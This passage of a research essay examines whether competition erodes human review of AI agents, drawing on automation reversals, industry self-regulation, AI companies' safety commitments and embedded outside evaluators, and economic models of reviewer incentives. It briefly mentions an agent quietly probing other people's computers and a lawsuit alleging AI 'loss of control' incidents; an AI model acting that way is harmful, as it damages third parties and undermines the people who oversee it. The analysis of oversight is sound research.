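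McDonald's ended its first attempt to automate drive-through ordering after about three years. It began testing an IBM system in 2021 and was using it in more than 100 restaurants when it decided to switch the system off by 26 July 2024. Customers had posted videos of the system's mistakes, and Ivanova mentions an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. According to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*, the company wouldn't comment on the system's accuracy. The trial covered roughly 1% of McDonald's approximately 14,000 US restaurants. Staff at the others had kept taking orders, so the company didn't have to rebuild that skill.

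The return to human order-taking didn't last. McDonald's had told Fortune (2024) that the trial gave it confidence that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future. Its competitor Taco Bell was expanding a similar system a little over a month after McDonald's ended the IBM partnership. By June 2026, McDonald's was testing a new system, built with Google, at five restaurants in the Chicago area. According to Techlicious' *McDonald's quietly tests AI drive-thru ordering at 5 Chicago locations*, a franchise owner claimed that the system completed about 90% of orders without human help, but McDonald's had not confirmed this figure. The company plans to start a US rollout in 2027. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) describes how the new system also weighs bags before they leave the window, which automates a check on orders as well as order-taking.

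### Ford's quality engineers

Ford is the case closest to human oversight because its AI tools were used to check quality. In June 2026, the carmaker said that these tools had worked less well than expected and that it had turned to 350 experienced engineers over three years, some newly recruited and some promoted. The engineers helped find defects and investigate problems. According to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire Staff Quickly*, some had worked at Ford before and others came from its suppliers.

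Ford's move is good evidence that a company can bring back experienced checkers while they are still available to hire. It is weaker evidence of how much human checking returned. Ford has not said that it had dismissed all 350 engineers because of AI, and those it promoted had never left. The recovery can't be measured unless Ford publishes how many quality engineers it had before it introduced the AI tools, and what share of its inspections people did before, during and after. Ford still uses AI for quality control alongside the engineers.

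### Surveys of reversed layoffs

Several companies that sell staffing or personnel services have tried to measure how common such reversals are. IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned*, People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked to return* and УНІАН's *ШІ не виправдав очікувань* report some of the results in the table.

| Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
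| Robert Half, a staffing firm | 2,000 US hiring managers | 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation, then rehired for it |
| Orgvue, which sells workforce planning | Organisations that had dismissed workers because of AI | 32% had to rehire staff |
| Careerminds, which helps companies with layoffs | 600 personnel managers involved in AI-related layoffs | 33% had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 36% more than half |
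| SHL, which sells recruitment tests | Over 1,000 workers each in the US and UK | Nearly one in five US workers said AI had cost them their job and their employer had then asked them back |
| Visier, which analyses personnel data | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies | About 5.3% of dismissed employees returned to their old employer |

All five sponsors would benefit if companies believed that layoffs are hard to get right, and some of the figures look unreliable. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* gives Robert Half's result as 29%. SHL's result is hard to believe as reported, because if its sample represented all US workers, tens of millions of them would have lost a job to AI and been invited back. People Matters instead presents it in a headline as a share of *laid-off* workers, which is a much smaller claim.

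Visier's figure is the most useful because it comes from employment records rather than managers' memories. But as УНІАН describes it, the figure covers dismissed employees in general, so it isn't a rate for AI layoffs. Lenta.ru's *Уволенные из-за ИИ сотрудники стали возвращаться в прежние офисы* (2025) describes the same people as workers replaced by AI. It quotes Visier's Andrea Derler, who suspects that AI may be just a convenient explanation for some layoffs, in which case rehiring those workers doesn't reverse any automation.

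The low figure from Visier and the high figures from the surveys could all be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a company cuts 100 roles and later refills 30, five of them with the people who held them before. Robert Half would count it as a company that rehired, Careerminds would record that 30% of the roles came back, and Visier would record that 5% of the people returned.

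Only one of these results concerns oversight. Of the managers in Robert Half's survey who reported rehiring, 38% (about 12% of all 2,000 surveyed) said the work had needed more human oversight or quality control than expected. Some companies evidently found they had cut too much checking, but the answers don't show how much they restored.

Most companies may have had no AI-related cuts to reverse. In October 2025, the research firm Gartner surveyed 321 leaders of customer service departments, and only 20% had reduced their staff while adopting AI. In another Gartner survey, of 350 large organisations, about 80% reported cuts as part of their AI projects. The surveys covered different people and different kinds of work, so a reversal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which group it applies to. Gartner and Forrester have each forecast that around half of certain AI-related cuts will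 be undone.

### What a reversal proves

A reversal shows that a company could return to human workers at that time and at that cost. The three clear reversals were inexpensive. Klarna could use freelancers, Commonwealth Bank still had its staff, and McDonald's had automated only a small part of its business. None of the three had gone years without people who could do the work. A company that had would probably pay more, and might have to persuade people it had dismissed to come back. In SHL's survey, only 6.6% of US workers ruled out returning to a former employer, but nearly half would want a significant pay rise.

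These cases also don't cleanly test for a ratchet, in which human staffing stays low even after the original cause of the cut goes away. If Klarna cut staff because it overestimated its chatbot, that cause had weakened by 2025, and human staffing partly recovered. If it cut staff because of pressure to reduce costs before going public, as Leggett suspects, the pressure was still there when the hiring began. In that case, the reversal shows that poor results can outweigh the pressure, but it doesn't show what would happen if the pressure eased.

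Bringing people back also may not increase oversight, because they may do the work themselves without checking what the AI does. Suppose a chatbot answers 600 of a company's 900 daily inquiries, and nobody reads its answers. The company then hires staff to take over 100 of the chatbot's inquiries. People now handle 44% of inquiries instead of 33%, but they still check none of the chatbot's answers.

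Klarna's promise that customers can always reach a person adds a limited check, since customers can get someone to correct the mistakes they notice. It doesn't catch the mistakes they miss, because someone who believes a wrong answer about a refund has no reason to ask for a person.

New staff may not have the skill of those who left. Leggett says Klarna had laid off people with institutional knowledge, and Forrester expects most companies to refill jobs with cheaper workers abroad. A company can therefore return to its old headcount and still have less review capacity, at least until the new people have enough practice.

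### Failures that nobody announces

News reports can't show how often companies reverse automation. Reporters write about Klarna because its chief executive boasted about AI and then changed his mind, but they have little reason to cover a company that quietly keeps a mediocre chatbot. Companies also don't always publicise reversals, Lucy Beaumont of SHL says in Boston 25 News' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, perhaps because shareholders liked the original cuts. So the known cases don't include every reversal, and the reports don't count the companies that stayed automated.

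Many companies seem to keep investing in AI after disappointing results. Ivanova reports that IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives and found that only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. Nearly two-thirds of the executives said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. IBM sells AI, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often AI projects disappoint. The survey didn't establish what happened to the disappointing projects, but it does show that fear of falling behind rivals can keep a company investing in AI whatever the results.

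Some reversals also look larger than they were because the automation was never complete. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested Klarna's chatbot in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to human support, and he called it "basically" a filter. If a company overstates how many people its AI has replaced, hiring a few more can look like a reversal.

### Following every company that automated

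A better study would list companies when they automate a particular job, such as answering customers or reviewing code, and follow all of them. For each year after automation, it would calculate what share of the companies still automated at the start of the year reversed during that year. If lost capacity makes reversing harder, this share should fall over time.

But the reversal rate would also fall for a less worrying reason, which is that each year fewer of the companies still using AI have bad AI. Suppose 100 companies automate, and the AI works well at 60 of them and badly at 40. Each year, half of the remaining companies with bad AI go back to using people, while those with good AI never do. In the first year, 20 of the 100 companies reverse, or 20%. In the second year, 10 of the remaining 80 do, or 12.5%, and in the third, 5 of the remaining 70, or 7%. The rate drops by almost two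 thirds, although a company with bad AI is just as likely to reverse in the third year as in the first.

The comparison therefore has to be between companies whose AI is currently failing. A faulty update from a large supplier would provide one, because it would hit all of the supplier's customers at once, some of them six months after they had automated and others three years after. If the second group were slower to bring people back at the same error rate, time without people would be the likely reason. Researchers could then look at how many of the original staff each company still had. If long-automated companies that had kept a core of experienced staff returned as quickly as recent ones, lost capacity would explain the delay. (Companies that keep such a core may also trust AI less to begin with, so researchers would need to know why they kept it.)

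It also matters who the affected companies compete with. Some would compete mainly with other customers of the same supplier, whose AI would have the same fault and who would have the same reason to return to human work. Others would compete with companies whose AI still worked. If only the first group brought people back, competition would probably explain why the second group stayed automated.

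A study of these reversals would have to record what people did after they returned, including how much of the AI's work they checked. It would also have to run for a long time, since one that ended in 2025 would have counted McDonald's as a company that had gone back to using people.

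## Agreements among rivals in practice

The companies in these cases changed course on their own. A company that gains from cutting safety may refrain only if its rivals do too. In models of repeated play, that requires rivals to notice a cut soon and someone to impose a penalty larger than the gain. It also matters whether firms outside the agreement can take customers from those inside. Chemical companies and nuclear operators in the United States both tried to maintain safety by agreement, with very different results.

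### Responsible Care

In the 1980s the chemical industry lost the public's trust, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so each company's reputation depended on the others' conduct. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association started Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

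The programme told companies which procedures to have but not how far to reduce pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

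King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Large and well-known companies, which had the most reputation to lose, were also more likely to be members.

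Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the yearly reduction in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points at non-members but only about 2 points at members. King and Lenox also tested emissions relative to the rest of the industry more strictly, by comparing each company only with itself over time. Members again did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because this test relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years. The study therefore provides no evidence that the programme made members improve faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down. The programme may even have helped non-members improve by drawing public attention to them.

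Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three problems with such schemes: poor performers join to look better, members make less effort than they promised, and outsiders share the benefits without contributing. Responsible Care was vulnerable to all three because people outside a company could not easily detect breaches and nobody punished them. By 2002 the industry had given it a new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

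### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the operators transformed safety at their plants. The title refers to the risk they shared, since an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Part of this risk was financial. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, points out that the federal Price-Anderson Act in effect made the plants one another's insurers.

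INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect every plant. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, it also shows the companies' chief executives a ranking of the plants from best to worst in a closed session once a year. INPO has stronger sanctions than embarrassment. It has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Membership is voluntary, but Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

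Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But as King and Lenox note, he also pointed to conditions that the chemical industry lacked: there were few operators, the NRC stood ready to act, and regulation limited economic competition. An operator that saved money by skimping on maintenance had little chance of using it to take a rival's customers. INPO is therefore better evidence that inspections and penalties can work together than that they can hold up in a race. Because the NRC supervised the same plants throughout, a case study can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

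The arrangement also did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking water had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's head, leaving a layer a quarter of an inch thick. According to Lochbaum (2017), managers had repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. Neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped them, although both had existed for more than twenty years.

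### Promises by AI companies

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (2024) found more testing for flaws and more watermarking of AI-generated content. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the companies' answers, said it was unclear whether they would have done this without the commitments. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, but there was no similar group of AI companies outside the White House commitments to use for comparison.

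At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set in advance. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks by the deadline. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to tell whether the company follows it. Each company sets its own limits and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause. The Seoul commitments carry no penalties and require no inspections, so they resemble Responsible Care more than INPO.

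In 2026 the proposals shifted to the speed of development. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, followed by coordination between companies and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access".

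On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary.

Outsiders learn little from a company's signature if companies that don't intend to keep the promise can sign just as easily. If half of all companies intend to keep a promise and every company signs, a signatory still has only a 50% chance of being sincere. But if 90% of the sincere companies and only 30% of the others would let an outsider inspect them and publish the findings, a company that does so has a 75% chance of being sincere. In Responsible Care, membership was if anything a slightly bad sign, because dirtier companies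 were more likely to join.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside checking of AI companies' internal work had begun before the September promises. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined several developers' most capable internal models and information about how they monitored their own use of AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, which makes it the closest thing in AI to INPO's rounds of inspections. However, the developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

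In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But evaluators at the lowest of three access levels, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

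On 16 November, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce planned to send staff for six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

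Apollo's team of six has four months, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and considers the evaluators credible, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The terms may still satisfy the weaker White House accord. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

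Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, employees who fear dismissal are less likely to tell an evaluator about a cut in oversight.

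| Arrangement | Who can see a breach | When others learn of it | Penalty | Firms outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, as King and Lenox studied it | The company itself | When the company reports it | Expulsion, never used | Share some of the benefits |
| INPO | Visiting inspectors | Chief executives see a yearly ranking | Peer pressure, possible action by the NRC | Struggle to get insurance |
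| Seoul commitments | Mostly the company itself | When the company reports it | None | Not bound |
| White House accord | The company and its chosen evaluator | Depends on the evaluator's terms | None set by the accord | Not bound |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees | When METR publishes | Bad publicity | Not covered |
| OpenAI's pilots | Four evaluators with limited access | After OpenAI can request redactions | Bad publicity | Not covered |

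Anthropic gives up more under its arrangement, because it cedes control over what outsiders can publish. By early December the arrangement had been running for about seven weeks, while Transluce's work was scheduled but had not started. It was too early to tell from either whether a company would keep its evaluators after an embarrassing report.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants evaluators to give it time to fix problems before they publish. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but if the finding is a cut in oversight, rivals also learn of it later. The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal models is a larger gap, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress before deployment can make cheating worthwhile.

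OpenAI describes the four assessments as concerning models' behaviour, training and automated safeguards. None is stated to aim at measuring how much of the agents' work people check. METR could measure this at Anthropic, where its remit includes safety practices.

### Who would punish a breach

An evaluator can publish a damaging report but can't fine a company or stop its training runs. Rivals could respond to such a report by cutting their own safety, as in the repeated-game models, or by withdrawing other kinds of cooperation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that the two companies tested each other's public models in 2025. Soon afterwards, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies called unrelated to the tests. Even if they were right, the episode shows how easily a commercial dispute can end mutual inspection.

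Courts and regulators can punish a company without making anyone else less safe. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The threat of such lawsuits could support voluntary promises as the NRC supported INPO, although this lawsuit is not a penalty for breaking the accord and its allegations remain unproved. Similarly, King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective schemes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation.

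### Competition law, incumbents and outsiders

An agreement to develop AI more slowly could break competition law. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how an industry can penalise members that break a joint agreement. A safety motive isn't necessarily a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

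Companies can reduce this risk by acting separately. Each can admit evaluators and publish their findings without agreeing with its rivals on how fast to move or how much oversight to keep. But companies that can't discuss terms may disagree about what counts as a breach. A law that set common requirements would avoid both problems.

Such requirements could protect large companies from new competitors. If hosting evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Lawmakers could limit the burden by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable systems. Large companies' influence over the rules is harder to remove. Critics quoted by CNBC compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

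A purely voluntary agreement does less to keep newcomers out, but it lets them gain from others' restraint. Jennifer Nash notes that companies can enjoy many of a trade association's benefits without joining. In an AI race, an outsider could also win customers while the signatories wait. The outsider's gains matter less while it is far behind, because the leaders can still hold back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Once it reaches the frontier, the others have to bring it into the agreement or make staying outside expensive, as the nuclear industry's insurers did.

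## Separating competitive pressure from growing reliability

An agreement among rivals to restore human review makes sense only if competition lowered it. If companies check less because their AI agents make fewer errors that matter, an agreement would require checks they no longer need. We can't tell which cause is responsible from review rates alone, because agents have improved while the companies using them have been racing.

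### The same cut for two reasons

Suppose it costs $5 to review one item of an agent's work, review catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the company $500. If 2% of items contain an error, review saves $8 an item (0.02 × 0.8 × $500), so it is worth doing. If the agent improves and only 1% of items contain an error, review saves $4 an item and the company should stop.

Now suppose the agent doesn't improve, but a rival stops reviewing and delivers sooner. The delay from review then loses the company another $4 of business per item. Review now costs $9 per item in total and saves $8, so the company stops reviewing even though the error rate is still 2%. The review rate alone would show the same drop in both cases.

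| Error rate | Review saves | If no rival skips review (cost $5) | If a rival skips review (cost $9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $12 | Keep | Keep |
| 2% | $8 | Keep | Stop |
| 1% | $4 | Stop | Stop |

Review breaks even at an error rate of 1.25% without such a rival and 2.25% with one, so competition changes the decision only when the error rate is between those two figures. A company whose error rate has fallen to 1% would drop review with or without such a rival, even if its managers talk only about their rivals.

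Sometimes a company ends review only when competition and growing reliability act together. Suppose its agent's error rate falls from 3% to 2% in the same year that a rival stops reviewing. If only the agent had improved, the company would keep review, which would save $8 and cost $5. If only the rival had stopped, the company would also keep review, which would save $12 and cost $9. With both changes, review saves $8 and costs $9, so the company ends it. We then can't say what percentage of the cut was due to competition, although the company would still resume review if the rival did.

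The cause also affects whether cutting review is wasteful. If both companies stop reviewing at an error rate of 2%, neither gains customers from the other. Each saves $5 an item on review but loses $8 to errors, so each is $3 worse off. However, a company that keeps reviewing may lose business partly because customers benefit from speed. If they value faster delivery at $4 an item, dropping review is right even at 2%.

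### When less review is right

The case for less review is stronger if people can tell in advance where an agent is likely to fail. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 items, all of them in 100 items that staff can recognise as difficult. Reviewing everything costs $5,000 and saves $4,000. Reviewing only the difficult items saves the same $4,000 but costs $500. The review rate falls from 100% to 10% without letting more errors through.

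Adding a human checker may also help less than expected. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring of Purdue University describes a study of hundreds of radiologists. On average, those with an AI diagnostic tool performed about as well as those without it, although the tool alone beat roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. Moehring suggests that companies might get better results by automating the decisions the AI is confident about and giving people the harder ones.

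A lower error rate doesn't prove that a company needs less review, though. If an agent stops making small mistakes but keeps making serious ones, the average remaining error will cost more. In the example, if the error rate halves to 1% but the average cost of an error doubles to $1,000, review still saves $8 an item.

Accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A company that switched from the first to the second could cut review by about a quarter with almost no change in accuracy.

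Total harm can grow even as each item becomes safer. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to a review agency, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%. A company might therefore be right that each item needs less checking, while outsiders are also right that its agents do more damage overall.

### Rare errors and the price of vigilance

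Oversight can also fall too far when a company has no rival. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what happens when a company can't see how carefully its reviewers work. As an AI makes fewer errors, careful checking is less likely to find one, so reviewers have less reason to check carefully. A more reliable AI therefore makes it more expensive to keep reviewers vigilant, which Bastani and Cachon call the "human-AI contracting paradox."

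Suppose the $5 in the example is what it costs a reviewer, in effort, to check an item properly. The reviewer could also approve it unread. The company can't see the difference, so it pays a bonus for each item that turns out to be correct. At an error rate *p*, careful checking raises the chance of a correct item by 0.8*p*, so the bonus must be at least

5/(0.8*p*).

The payment is $312.50 at an error rate of 2%, $625 at 1% and $6,250 at 0.1%, and the company would make it on almost every item. The company would rather give up review than make this payment, even at 2%, where careful review would prevent $8 of losses for $5 of effort.

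In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More complicated formulas may slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the required payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer. Their model rules out fines and assumes reviewers care only about money and effort. Professional pride or fear of dismissal could keep real reviewers careful for less pay.

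Yin and colleagues also propose planting errors and paying reviewers who catch them. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a careful reviewer has a 4% chance per item of earning the bonus. A $125 bonus therefore pays the reviewer an average of $5 per item, enough to offset $5 of effort, and the company's cost stays the same however reliable the AI is. The errors have to look natural, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's actual mistakes. Their experiments used existing data and assumed how reviewers would respond, so the scheme still needs testing with real reviewers.

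Planted errors can also help show why oversight fell. If reviewers catch many more errors once they earn a bonus for it, while the AI and the rivals stay the same, poor incentives were at least part of the problem. But the scheme doesn't make unnecessary review worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1%, review prevents only $0.40 of losses per item, so a company that pays $5 per item for it is wasting money.

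Wharton's summary lists three other ways a company might respond to the paradox: it could limit its use of AI, let the AI run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) likewise find, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, that a company that wants effort from its staff may invest less in the reliability of its AI. A race could make limited use and less reliable AI hard to sustain, because rivals that used better AI, or used AI more widely, would take customers. Competition might then push a company to let its AI run unchecked even if no rival had cut its own review.

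### Commercial reasons to keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that businesses have their own reasons to control AI, since a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be useful. They expect companies to find new methods of human control as AI advances. For accidents with civilian AI, they think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but there was no equivalent race for nuclear power. The damage from a nuclear power accident would be local, and in many countries the public turned against the technology.

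Some evidence from other industries suggests that competition can improve safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* summarises a study in which companies under more competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. The researchers conclude that competition deters misconduct. If customers or workers can punish a careless company by leaving, competition gives them other companies to go to.

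The argument is weaker when a company doesn't bear all the harm from its errors. Suppose each error costs the company $500 and outsiders another $500. At an error rate of 1%, review prevents $8 of harm for $5, but the company saves only $4, so it stops reviewing. A monopolist would make the same mistake. Competition makes this worse if customers care more about speed than about harm to others, because they will choose the company that checks less.

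Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore works best for errors that customers notice and can trace to a supplier. A company whose agents send out wrong invoices will soon hear from its customers. It is less likely to lose customers over an agent that quietly probes someone else's computers, unless the victim finds out who did it.

### Predictions that differ

Companies should respond differently to the same event depending on whether competition or growing reliability led them to reduce human review. A third reason a company might not restore review is that rebuilding the team can cost more than the review would save.

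| Event | If competition keeps review low | If reliability keeps it low | If sunk costs keep it low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival cuts review, but the company's own error rate hasn't changed | The company cuts too | No change | No change |
| A new model makes more errors | Review stays low while rivals skip it | Review rises | Review stays low until the losses justify rebuilding |
| Companies use the same AI in protected and contested markets | Less review in contested markets | Similar review in both | Less review wherever companies dismissed reviewers in the past |
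| Rivals restore review | The company follows | No change | No change |

A firm that cuts human review after a rival does may not be responding to competitive pressure. If a respected competitor stops checking its agents, managers may conclude that the agents are more reliable than they thought, and cut review for that reason even if they have lost no customers. A cut by a competitor that uses a different AI system for different work is a better test of competitive pressure, because managers would learn less from it about their own agents. In the laboratory race, players made more unsafe moves after their rival made one, even though they learned nothing new about the danger from the rival's move.

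Testing with a worse model separates competitive pressure from reliability only if errors rise by the right amount. If the error rate in the review example rises from 1% to 2%, a company without rivals brings review back, but one whose rival skips review doesn't. If the rate rises to 3%, both bring it back. To know which outcome to expect, researchers would need the company's own estimates of what errors and delays cost.

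If a company doesn't restore review after its rivals do, the cause could be either the AI's reliability or sunk costs. An audit of unreviewed work can help to distinguish them by measuring the current error rate. If review would clearly pay at that rate, ignoring the cost of rebuilding a review team, reliability can't be the explanation. A grant that covered the one-off rebuilding cost would then test directly for sunk costs. The grant would not help a company that was still losing $4 an item to a faster rival, because at an error rate of 2% that company would lose money on every review even if the new team were free.

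### Studies that isolated competition

Researchers in other fields have separated the effects of competition from those of other causes that can look the same. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so scientists have a reason to rush. A public database scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as how much fine detail the data can show.

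Hill and Stein measured how promising each protein structure was by predicting its citations from facts that scientists knew before they started work on it. The most promising structures were more likely to end in a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures over two months sooner than the least promising ones, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. But their quality might be lower because promising proteins are harder to solve, just as an agent's work might get less review because it is easier to trust.

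To test whether difficulty explained the lower quality of promising structures, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups tasked with solving a wide variety of structures. Those groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had much less reason to be first. If difficulty were the explanation, their promising structures should have been worse by just as much. Quality did fall somewhat in these groups, but it fell further in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the extra drop of 0.4 standard deviations, and more than four months of lost time, to competition. In their survey experiment, scientists who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

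Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but nearly always by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The recovery came from new work on the same proteins, and competition continued, so it doesn't show that the original laboratories became more careful.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) is about a market in which businesses sell inspections. New York licenses private garages to test cars for faulty emissions controls. The state fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. But owners want their cars to pass, and a failed test made them 11% less likely to return the next year. Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage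 points. Since only 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed.

Stations with more neighbours might have passed more cars because the cars they tested were better kept, or because nearby stations taught each other how to cheat. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at stations that test only the vehicles of one organisation, such as a police department or a university. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of neighbours. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. New stations were the most lenient, which suggests that a new entrant may lower its standards first and established companies then follow.

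The emissions study also supports the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Competition rewarded stations for weaker checks because owners of polluting cars wanted to pass and the public bore the harm from the exhaust.

A similar comparison may be possible for AI agents inside a single company. Suppose the same agent writes code for a product that has competitors and for internal tools that don't. If the review rate falls from 90% to 70% for the product and from 90% to 80% for the tools, the product's extra 10-point drop estimates the effect of competition. The estimate is valid only if the agent improved equally on both kinds of work and errors in each remained as serious as before. It would be too low if the rush on the product also led people to review the tools less.

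### What companies say about their reasons

Two AI companies have safety policies that take their rivals' behavior into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to lower those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that its adjustment won't add much to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

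In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with a Responsible Scaling Policy under which it would no longer halt development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision to halt therefore depends on Anthropic's place in the race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

Both policies are good evidence that the companies consider rivals when they decide how careful to be. Both rules can be relaxed even if the company's own models haven't become safer. But the policies don't show that competition has reduced human review of agents. OpenAI's clause permits a change but doesn't prove that one has happened, and both documents cover safeguards and pauses, not how many of an agent's changes people read. A company could also refuse to pause when a rival is ahead but keep extensive internal review because unreliable agents waste its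 time.

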